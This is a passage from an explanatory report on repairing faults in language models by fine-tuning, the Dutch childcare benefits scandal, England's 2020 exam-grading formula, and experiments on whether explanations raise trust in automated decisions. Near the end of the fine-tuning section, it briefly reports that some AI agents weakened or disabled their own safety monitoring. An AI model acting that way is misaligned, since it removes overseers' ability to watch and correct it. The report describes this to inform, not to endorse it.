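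In Qwen, however, localised fine-tuning was clearly better. It cut the burden by about 85% while training less than a quarter as many parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved a similar cut but taught the model to ask less in general. It also created a new fault. In 9 to 15 of every 100 cases, the model asked again after receiving an answer. As with the parents in Amsterdam, a developer who measured only the original fault would have missed this.

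An experiment on Gemma suggests why a narrow repair can go wrong. When fine-tuning could change only three of the model's 26 layers, the model could not learn the corrections. With eight to 12 layers, it learned to act correctly on clear requests but never to ask about ambiguous ones, so a test with only clear requests would have missed the problem. It needed 18 layers to learn to do both.

Phi-4's result was mixed partly because of how the researchers measured success. Phi-4 already asked few needless questions, so most of the supervisor's burden came from watching, which a repair reduces only slowly. The burden fell by 28%, 49.5% and 72% in the three runs, while total failures fell by 64%, 61% and 91%. But the second run also lost 11 useful questions, one more than the limit.

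### Two rules that failed to predict the outcome

A developer would like to know before training which method will work. After the first two model families, Zavattari and colleagues thought they could predict this. They had found another direction, which they called style, by comparing the model's activations when it was told to always ask with those when it was told to never ask. In Qwen, the style direction was almost unrelated to the decision direction (a cosine of about 0.12, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). In Gemma, the cosine was about 0.52. So they wrote down the rule that localised fine-tuning works when the two directions are separate and fails when they overlap.

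OLMo-3 had the lowest cosine, 0.07. The rule predicted that localised fine-tuning would pass and ordinary fine-tuning would fail, but the opposite happened. The researchers then wrote down a revised rule that also accounted for how deep in the model the decision was. Both rules correctly predicted that localised fine-tuning would fail in Mistral Nemo.

The original rule predicted that Phi-4 would pass, and the revised one predicted that it would lose too many useful questions. In the first run, Phi-4 kept enough of them but missed the target for the burden, so both rules were wrong. The researchers then stopped, as they had agreed in advance, rather than keep adjusting rules to fit five models.

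When they repeated the experiment on Phi-4, the second run lost too many useful questions, as the revised rule had predicted, and the third passed everything, as the original rule had. Depending on which run came first, the same model could have seemed to confirm either one. (The researchers recorded these predictions in their own notes, not in a public registry, so readers have to take their word for the timing. But people seldom invent predictions that fail.)

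### A working part under suspicion, and a fault outside the model

Models that ask needless questions do not seem to be mistaking clear requests for ambiguous ones, so a developer who trained a model to recognise ambiguity better might not fix the problem. Zavattari and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell from the activations whether a request was clear. In four families, it classified requests as clear even when the model went on to ask. The direction for ambiguity was also almost unrelated to the direction for asking.

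The researchers also pushed the activations in Qwen and Gemma strongly towards "clear". This removed at most one of Qwen's 74 needless questions and none of Gemma's 76, so the obvious repair would have targeted a part that already worked. The evidence is weaker for OLMo-3 and Mistral Nemo because nobody ran this last test on them. Needless questions in Phi-4 did tend to come with real uncertainty in the activations, so the obvious repair might help there.

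Finding the responsible component can stop a developer from spending weeks improving the wrong thing. This use of interpretability does not depend on localised fine-tuning.

Another apparent fault came from the software around the models rather than their weights. The researchers had first planned to study models that asked a useful question, received the answer and then asked again, which three models did in 45% to 67% of cases. These models had no record of what they had asked. Before looking inside the models, the researchers changed the software to show each model its own earlier question, and the repeated questions disappeared completely in both models they tested.

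This fault was in the software, so an engineer could fix it in one place, as with the cerebral palsy error in Arkansas. Fine-tuning might have hidden the fault, but it might also have taught the model never to ask twice, even when it should. Ordinary fine-tuning later created a fault in Qwen that looked the same. The corrected software was already in use by then, so this second fault came from the training. A developer cannot tell from the symptom alone whether the software or the training is the cause.

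The test software also had faults. For OLMo-3, it failed to stop at the end of the model's reply and garbled some answers. This made the unrepaired model look worse than it was and every repair look better. The researchers found the problem by checking whether the unrepaired model behaved as it had during data collection. They recommend first trying the repairs that take the least work and are easiest to undo, starting with the software around the model and changing the weights last.

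### Why a map of the model may go out of date

Zavattari and colleagues do not know what decides whether localised fine-tuning will work. One possibility is that the responsible components move during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and repeatedly mapped the components responsible for each task during training. The components shifted considerably, even for tasks the models already did well. A developer who freezes everything outside the original map may therefore freeze components the repaired model would have used.

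The attention components, which pass information between words, moved much more than the MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues think localisation has looked successful partly because researchers have mostly tried it on facts, which depend on MLP blocks. That would fit ROME's success and the poor record of localised fine-tuning on needless questions, though nobody has tested the explanation on those models. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) proposes handling these shifts by predicting where the important components will be after fine-tuning. In Mistral-7B, the predictions matched the fine-tuned model better than maps of the original weights did.

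Another possible reason is that abilities share components. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that no set of weights contains only one ability. The amount of sharing seems to matter in practice. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the same data and knowledge-removal methods on different models, and found that models whose representations overlapped less lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. A developer repairing a finished model has to work with whatever overlap it already has.

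### Where localisation has helped, and what is known about larger models

Some localised repairs work better than ordinary fine-tuning. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repaired errors in mathematics and medicine in two models with 8 billion weights. They searched for small units that, when switched off, corrected wrong answers without spoiling right ones. They then fine-tuned only those units, about 1.4% of those searched. Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems rose from 80% to 91%, 3 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the models kept 99.4% of their average performance on eight other tests.

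This search may owe its success to looking directly for the units that correct the answer when altered, whereas causal tracing looks for the activations that carry information. It requires a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which developers have for school mathematics but not for a welfare office whose own staff disagree about which files are suspicious.

Other gains are smaller. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits at traced layers with edits at the last three layers of a Gemma 3 model. Edits at the traced layers scored 95.2% against 94.8% on whether the edit worked, and 75.0% against 70.9% on a finer test of whether it carried over to related questions. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that the located layers were important for removing information about particular people from models that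 handle both text and images.

None of these experiments involved an institution's decision about a person, and the largest model in the Pisa study had 14 billion weights. There is little evidence from larger models. Zavattari and colleagues cite a June 2026 test by Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria of a frontier mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. The sub-networks looked like separate modules, but most of that separation disappeared under causal testing. The test did not examine repair, but it gives little reason to expect more clearly separated components in larger models. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for why some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI plans to look for one partly by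 probing the models' internal activations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

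## Public trust after two national failures: Dutch childcare benefits and England's 2020 exam grades

Few people hear whether a repair to a hiring model worked, so such repairs hardly affect public trust. Two government failures were far more visible. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amsterdam built Smart Check partly to show that a government could do better. In England, the government cancelled exams during the pandemic, and a formula set students' grades instead. The authorities abandoned the formula in August 2020, four days after the A-level results came out.

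### How the Dutch model chose whom to check

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of their childcare costs, up to 96% if their income is low. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents who received too much have to repay the excess. In 2013 the authority began using a risk classification model to catch incorrect claims before paying them.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained eight of the model's scorecards and explained how the model worked in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The tax authority trained the model on past claims labelled correct or incorrect. Training produced a scorecard with points for each of several dozen indicators, and the points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. The more a claim resembled past incorrect claims,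 the higher it scored. The model scored each month's claims, and officials checked the 100 highest-scoring ones by hand. The tax authority also described the selection rule differently, as every claim above 0.8 plus the highest-scoring of the rest.

The official list *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* shows the indicators used in the risk model for childcare benefits each year from 2014 to 2019. They included the distance between home and nursery, the number of times a parent had moved house, the number of people registered at the address and the number of debts the parent had outstanding. If those debts included wrongful repayment demands and the model treated debts as a warning sign, one false accusation would have made the next more likely.

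The most controversial indicator was whether the parent had Dutch citizenship. On the May 2018 scorecard, it was worth 8 points or −1, depending on the answer. The director of the benefits division said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk score, though never enough on its own to produce a high score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Computable, the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

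By then the tax authority had already dropped the indicator, though not to remove a bias. It retrained the model regularly, and in 2018 it found that citizenship no longer helped to predict incorrect claims, so the indicator was removed that October. The authority attributed the change to better public information and an improved application form, which had reduced the number of errors. But an indicator can also stop improving predictions because other indicators already carry the same information, as the college rating did in the lender example. If that happened here, dropping citizenship would have changed very little for foreign parents. Comparing how often the model picked them before and after October 2018 would show whether it did.

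### What officials and parents could find out

Officials who received high-scoring childcare benefit claims could not see which indicators had produced the scores. The Dutch tax authority had a list of the model's points that anyone could have understood, but didn't show it to the staff who needed it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box and warns that eventually nobody may understand how a self-learning algorithm reaches a decision. That can happen with some models, but it hadn't happened with this one.

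This probably made the checks worse, because an official who knows only that the computer picked a claim has to treat the whole file as suspect. If the official knew that the claim scored high because the nursery is 60 kilometres from the family's home, they could ask about the nursery.

Parents knew even less than the Arkansas residents who appealed, who at least knew how many hours they had lost. A high score could delay parents' payments and lead to a request for more documents. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer, and that the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. A parent who has sent in her contract, invoices and bank statements cannot answer an accusation if nobody tells her which document is the problem.

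The tax authority also misled the regulator. In July 2017 it told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division conceded that its earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The tax authority later said that the model had used citizenship since 2013, but the regulator could not confirm this because the model's training before March 2016 had not been documented. Officials had also searched for claims by nationality outside the model, but the employee responsible had deleted the searches, citing privacy rules.

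The finance ministry published the model on 26 November 2021. Five days later, parliament asked which factors the model had used, when it had used them, and how heavily each had counted, according to the junior finance minister's reply (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). So even members of parliament who had the documents needed someone to explain them.

### How much of the harm came from the model

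According to the Pulitzer Center, the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. If the model sent officials only 100 claims a month, or 7,200 in six years, it can't have picked all of these parents. The monthly number may have varied, but the gap is large.

Parents could come under investigation by at least one other route. A team set up to fight organised fraud usually started with a tip about a childcare provider and then looked into the parents who used it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the tax authority's statement that the team did not use the model to choose these cases, though it sometimes looked up parents' risk scores afterwards. Officials discriminated without using a model. In one case, according to Amnesty International, they had a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals and investigated all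 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

Most of the harm to families came after the check. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit if a payment was late or incomplete, or if the contract lacked a signature. For example, a mother who received €12,000 in benefits and paid €200 too little of her own share could owe the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reclaim a small sum. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking it, and the parent lost the right to pay in instalments. Parents on low incomes had received the largest benefits, so they often owed the most.

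Officials also had a motive to be harsh, because the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection.

The model caused some of the discrimination in who was checked, but the recovery rules caused most of the financial damage. If a lottery had replaced the model under the same harsh rules, foreign parents would not have been picked more often, but parents would still have lost their homes over a missing signature. Under fair rules, a parent wrongly flagged by the same model would have waited for her money and sent in some documents, which is a real burden but not ruin.

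Amnesty International focused on the model but also blamed rigid readings of the law, obstructed procedures and officials who ignored warnings. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, which ended in 2024, found that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people.

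Even the second inquiry did not have all the evidence. Blik op Nieuws' *Dataomgeving Belastingdienst bleef jarenlang buiten beeld* reports that the tax authority moved at least 64 million unsorted files into a closed archive in 2019, and that nobody searched it for the inquiry. One employee had known about the archive since 2022, when officials were still gathering documents. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge of compensation, learned of it in July 2025, but parliament did not hear until April 2026. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'*, the cabinet regrets the delay and denies that anyone withheld the files on purpose.

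### Compensation since 2020

By October 2026, about 70,000 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 44,000 as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The 44,000 is a different count from the 35,000 people whom the authority falsely accused. The budget was approaching €12 billion, and State Secretary Palmen hoped to finish by the end of 2027.

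Recognised parents get back what the state wrongly took, plus damages, with a minimum of €30,000 each. All of them had been through this main assessment by February 2026, though about 7,400 were contesting the outcome, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The average payment was a little over €40,000, which for 44,000 parents comes to about €1.8 billion, less than a sixth of the budget.

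Much of the remaining work concerns parents who lost more than this, such as a house or a job. About 19,000 had applied for additional damages by March 2026, and 3,300 had received them, according to the Dutch government's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). Another 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 more years to handle their cases, so the government asked them to switch to a faster procedure.

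The state may also owe money to the children of affected parents. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one such parent. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

Officials can put a price on a lost career or a divorce without knowing why a claim scored 0.85, so these delays are not due to the model being hard to understand. The model's secrecy did matter for redress for discrimination. In 2021 Amnesty International criticised the compensation plan for offering nothing specific to parents whom the model had picked partly because they were not Dutch. To offer them specific redress, the state would have to work out whose citizenship had tipped the score, which requires the claim, the score and the scorecard used at the time.

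### How England's formula set a grade

When the British government cancelled exams in March 2020, Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject. It also asked them to rank all the pupils at their school taking that subject.

The teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using them would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out.

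Ofqual therefore used what it called the Direct Centre Performance model. Despite the name, it was a statistical formula whose rules people had written, and no program had learned it from examples of right and wrong grades. Ofqual compared several options and considered, among other things, how easily it could explain each one to schools. In simplified form, the formula predicted how many pupils at a school would get each grade:

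predicted share = share in past years + (share expected from this year's pupils − share expected from past pupils)

The part in brackets adjusts for how well pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils then received grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

Suppose 20 pupils at a school take history. In past years, 10% got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. This year's pupils did slightly better in earlier exams, so the formula moves five percentage points from D to A and awards three As, six Bs, eight Cs and three Ds. Their teacher had suggested six As, seven Bs, six Cs and one D.

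| Place in the ranking | Teacher's grade | Formula's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | A |
| 4 to 6 | A | B |
| 7 to 9 | B | B |
| 10 to 13 | B | C |
| 14 to 17 | C | C |
| 18 and 19 | C | D |
| 20 | D | D |

The pupil ranked fifth gets a B because only three As are available. Her teacher thinks she deserves an A, but only her ranking counts. If she needed an A for university, she has lost her place because of how older pupils at her school did in their exams.

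The formula lowers nine of the 20 grades in this example, each by one grade. Ofqual chose to report that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. The public paid more attention to the share of grades that were lowered. Across England, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had suggested. Both figures are correct, but a student can lose a university place because of a one-grade drop.

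Ofqual had tested the formula on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade. The prediction could still have been wrong by two grades or more for nearly one pupil in ten. Ofqual also compared demographic groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

Where a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, no formula could predict grades reliably, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades. These were generous, so pupils in small classes tended to benefit. Critics soon pointed out that private schools have more small classes.

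### What people could read before results day

Ofqual had been open about its plan. Ofqual (2020) announced in May, after a public consultation, that a school's past results would count for more than its teachers' grades. It had also decided that the formula would not allow for schools whose results were improving, because it thought doing so risked unfairness. In the consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of the process. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades Guidance for Teachers Students Parents and Carers* (2020) told families that all teachers' grades would be standardised.

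In spring 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered two of its fellows to advise Ofqual on its grading formula. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which the society thought would stop them from commenting on the formula for years, and they did not take part. Outside statisticians could therefore criticise the general plan, but they could not test the formula while there was still time to change it.

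The full technical report on England's formula came out with the A-level results on 13 August. It ran to 319 pages, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020). The public could therefore see the whole formula only after it had produced the grades.

### Four days in August

Pupils protested in the streets. On 17 August the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead, according to the government's *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). Pupils whose formula grade was higher kept it (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

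England reversed its grades much faster than the Netherlands provided redress, partly because the grading method was simple enough for people to debate over a weekend. It helped more that schools had already submitted their own grade for every pupil, so the exam boards only had to use those grades instead of the formula's. The Dutch tax authority had no second set of decisions to fall back on, and by the time it admitted the harm, families had already lost homes.

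As in Amsterdam, the repair fixed one unfairness but brought back another. Ofqual had designed the formula to keep grades comparable between schools and between years, and the teachers' grades were not comparable in either way. Pupils with strict teachers now had the disadvantage the formula was meant to remove, and they had less reason to protest because their grades had not gone down.

### What happened to trust

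A resignation and a street protest show that people were angry, but not how many trusted the government less or for how long. Repeated surveys measure this better. In Statistics Netherlands' yearly survey, trust in parliament rose in 2020 and then fell steeply in 2021 and 2022. The timing fits the scandal, but it also fits the pandemic, which first united people behind the government and then wore them out, and the more than nine months it took to form a new cabinet after the 2021 election. A national average can't separate the effects of these events, let alone the effect of one secret model.

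In England, too, it is hard to isolate the formula's effect on trust. Ofqual regularly surveys teachers, parents, pupils, universities and employers on their confidence in GCSEs and A levels, but any change between the surveys before and after August 2020 would combine the effects of the cancelled exams, the formula, the decision to drop it, and the generous grades that replaced its results. An employer, for example, might trust the 2020 grades less because the formula was used or because it was dropped.

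Whether parents claim childcare benefit may reveal more about the scandal's effect than what they say. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that only 3% of those entitled to it don't claim it, compared with 12% for the healthcare benefit, 11% for the rent benefit and 8% for the child budget. This suggests that the scandal didn't frighten many parents away, but childcare benefit is worth a lot of money, so they may claim it whether they trust the tax authority or not. The government doesn't know how many people stay away for fear of having to pay money back.

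The people the state harmed may be warier. Parents who want additional damages can use a government website, where they can get an offer within a month, or go through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where it takes about three months. Four out of five choose the foundation, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). They may not want to hand their case to the same state again, but the foundation also lets parents tell their story to a person, and some may prefer that to filling in a form.

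Other evidence is opinion, such as that of Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who has helped welfare recipients for decades. He told journalists for the Pulitzer Center story, "The government doesn't trust its people, and the people don't trust the government." He was describing many years of Dutch welfare policy, during which the government was suspicious of claimants long before it used a model.

It is easier to judge whether the Dutch tax authority deserved trust than whether people trusted it. The authority stopped its intensive checks on benefits in 2020 and began reintroducing them in stages in 2025, so parents were at less risk in between. But it left millions of files unsearched, and ministers waited nine months to tell parliament about the files, so parents still had good reasons to distrust the authority in 2026.

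### Was opacity to blame?

The Dutch case is weaker evidence that opacity destroys trust than it seems. Even the officials using the model did not know why it had picked someone, but most of the public could not have been reacting to that. When the cabinet resigned, the press and the regulator had revealed that a model existed and used nationality, but the ministry did not publish the model until ten months later. The public had instead heard about parents who had to repay tens of thousands of euros over small mistakes.

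The tax authority's refusal to tell parents what they had done wrong was a different kind of opacity, and it did do harm. It would have done the same harm if officials had chosen every case by hand, as they did with the Ghanaian applicants. A plain letter listing the missing documents, with no mention of an algorithm, could have helped many parents clear their names. It would not have helped a parent who really had forgotten a signature, because under the rules she would still have owed the full amount.

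England's formula, the obvious counterexample, lost most of its support just when people could finally read it, but this does not show that openness destroyed trust. The method and the grades came out on the same day, and few students read the 319-page report before deciding that their grade was unfair. The general idea had been public since May without an uproar. The 89% who supported its aims had chosen to respond to a consultation, and they were judging a principle before anyone knew who would lose by it.

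Because the method was public, pupils in England could object specifically that a school's past results could cap a good pupil's grade. For years, Dutch parents could not make a comparable argument about their own cases. If an explanation is meant to help people contest a decision, England's worked, even though the formula lost its legitimacy as a result. A government that publishes its method to gain trust should expect the method to lose legitimacy in the same way when people have good reasons to object.

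In both the Netherlands and England, losing money or a university place is enough to explain most of the anger. Better explanations might have changed what people were angry at more than how angry they were. Neither case can settle how much explanations matter, because nobody in either country received the same decision both with and without an explanation, a comparison that experiments can make.

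## Experiments on whether explanations raise public trust

In a survey experiment, researchers can show two groups the same decision and explain it to only one. They assign people to the groups at random, so any difference in trust that is too large to be chance must come from the explanation. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short invented stories that participants read and rate. They allow a comparison that was impossible in the Netherlands and England, but participants have nothing real at stake, such as a home or a university place.

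### A refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud

Governments use the word "transparency" to mean either publishing an algorithm so that anyone can inspect it or telling a person why it produced a particular result. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested the two separately, calling them accessibility and explainability. In one scenario, the government refused a visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion (room for their own judgement). In the other, someone was suspected of welfare fraud, where officials have much more discretion.

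Explanations affected trust more than access did. The effect partly extended to trust in the human decision-maker, which matters to anyone who has to defend a software decision, like the bank clerk in the first example. But the effects varied between the two stories, so the experiment doesn't establish a general rule for how much trust an explanation adds.

It makes sense that access does less for the people affected, since a welfare recipient who downloaded Rotterdam's published fraud model would find no explanation of why it had flagged her. Publication still lets outsiders look for biases, and a city that acts on their findings becomes more trustworthy even if most residents never hear about it.

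*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanations raised trust in both experiments, but publishing the algorithm raised it only in the replication, so the benefit of publishing is still in dispute. Transparency also had greater effects when officials had more discretion, possibly because an explanation tells people more when the official could have decided either way. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

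### Five versions of the same letter

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) examines what an explanation needs to contain. Its 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 on age, gender and education. Each person read three stories, in which an Afghan asylum seeker wanted to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate in business psychology applied for a master's degree in psychology. After each story, participants read a letter with the authority's decision. The letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

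The letter had five versions. The shortest daycare letter said only that the authority could not offer the child a place, and the others added some kind of reason. Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The figures below are based on their regression, which adjusts for the story and for participants' age, gender, education and whether they had children. Gains are relative to the letter without reasons.

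| Version | What the daycare letter added | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision | Remaining advantage of the human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | Nothing | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reason | The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and alternative | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
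| Rule and cause | The centres she chose had no free places | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

People considered human decisions fairer than automated ones, whichever letter they read. But reasons about the individual case reduced the difference by about two thirds, because they improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones. The difference almost disappeared in the university story (0.06 to 0.08 points). It was about 0.2 points in the refugee story, which could be due to chance, and remained clear in the daycare story.

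An automated decision that stated its cause scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision without reasons, so a specific reason mattered more to the people reading these letters than whether a human had made the decision. This comparison matters to an agency with too few staff to write proper letters.

The last two versions correspond to the standard questions "Why Not" and "How to be That". On average, people rated them about equally fair. But in the daycare story, they rated the letter that stated the cause as fairer, perhaps because the other letter could seem to blame the mother for wanting a centre within walking distance.

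These effects are large for a few extra sentences, but in separate analyses of each story, the letter, the decision-maker and the participants' own characteristics together accounted for only 7% to 12% of the variation in ratings. The experiment also measured perceived fairness, which is closer to legitimacy than to trust because someone can accept that a refusal was fair and still not want to rely on the office that sent it.

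### Police advice and a survey in three countries

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, measured trust more directly, including whether people would follow an algorithm's recommendation. They built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. The police tool assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*.

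In the first experiment, 717 people got a recommendation with no explanation, an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested instructions for getting the result the person wanted. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust, and suggested that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content.

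Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found smaller effects among nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems, from finance, health, public services, employment, online commerce and digital media. Everyone read a neutral description of each system, and some also read a non-technical explanation. The explanation modestly increased people's willingness to let the system decide, but privacy concerns persisted.

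The smaller effect is consistent with the German result. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi compared an explanation with a description, so even people who got no explanation knew something about the system. Their explanations also covered how a system works in general, not why it had refused a particular person. In the German experiment, too, a general rule added much less than a reason specific to the individual case.

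### Warning people that nobody can check the system

The experiments described so far added an explanation and tested whether trust rose. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, instead warned people that AI decisions can be hard to understand. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail.

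For each subject, participants read one of five texts, chosen at random. The first described how officials do the work today. The second described how AI could do it and what the benefits would be. The other three each described the same benefits but also warned that the government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people might be unable to challenge the decisions, or that the decisions would be hard to assess.

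When only the benefits were described, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on an index of whether the government acts in citizens' interests and makes quick, good decisions, but people still felt a greater loss of control. Adding any of the warnings to the benefits lowered trust below the level for human officials. The sense of losing control, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.14 with human officials to 5.43 with the warning about assessment. About two thirds or more of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

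This is evidence that hearing about opacity can reduce trust, but it does not isolate opacity as the cause. The text on assessment also raised concerns about data privacy, which could have produced part of the effect. The other two warnings, about dependence and about decisions that people cannot challenge, had nearly the same effect on the sense of control (5.43 and 5.36). Participants may therefore have been reacting to bad news about AI in general.

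The comparison with human officials was also uneven, because no text warned that a tax inspector's reasoning can be hard to check or that a welfare officer's decision can be hard to overturn. A sixth text with such a warning would show how much of the fall in trust was specific to AI. Without it, the experiment shows that people can trust a government less after learning about a risk, but not that they would still trust its old system after learning about that system's risks.

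### What people give up for an explanation

Almost everyone likes explanations when they involve no trade-off. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people across seven studies. Five studies asked only how important explanations were. In the other two, which included 1,456 of the participants, explanations came with lower accuracy. The paper uses "interpretability" to mean whether someone can explain an AI's decision in non-technical terms, which is closer to what this report calls explainability.

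The researchers first asked people how important it was that an AI be explainable, even if it performed accurately. Representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom both gave an average rating of about 3.7 out of 5. Explainability mattered most for parole decisions and least for organising photos. To find out why, the researchers varied the details of the same application, such as allocating vaccines. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce.

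The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though they had said explanations mattered most in those situations.

The preference was not strong, however. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was 0.32 points from indifference, and the published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so many answers must have favoured explanations. The effects of stakes and scarcity were also extremely small in that study, where each person saw only one combination of the two. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions might have pushed people towards accuracy by defining it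 as making fewer mistakes.

They worry that the public will accept what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt, which means relying on answers that work without knowing why. For example, a doctor can prescribe an effective drug without knowing how it works, but this becomes a problem if the patient takes a second drug that reacts badly with it. Officials can also use supposed complexity as an excuse. When a plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

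### Medicine, hiring and criminal justice

Few people have thought about the question before, and answering it with a slider takes only seconds. Jurors in two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, had five days to consider it. In each city, 18 members of the public heard and questioned expert witnesses and discussed the choice in small groups. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 36 jurors voted on three systems in four situations.

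| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors pointed out that accuracy saves lives and that a bad transplant match wastes a kidney somebody else could have used. Jurors who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that staff could use them to find and correct a system's biases. An explanation can help a rejected job applicant choose a course to take before applying again, but knowing how a computer recognised a stroke does little for the patient.

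High stakes alone therefore do not make people prefer accuracy to explanation. A criminal justice decision can take away years of someone's freedom, yet 28 of the 36 jurors chose a system that gave at least some explanation. One possible reason is that accuracy has a clearer meaning in medicine. Doctors can usually find out whether a patient has had a stroke. In hiring, nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done, and in Amsterdam even the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. A juror who doubts that a system uses the right definition of a good candidate has reason to want an explanation before accepting a claim that it is 95% accurate.

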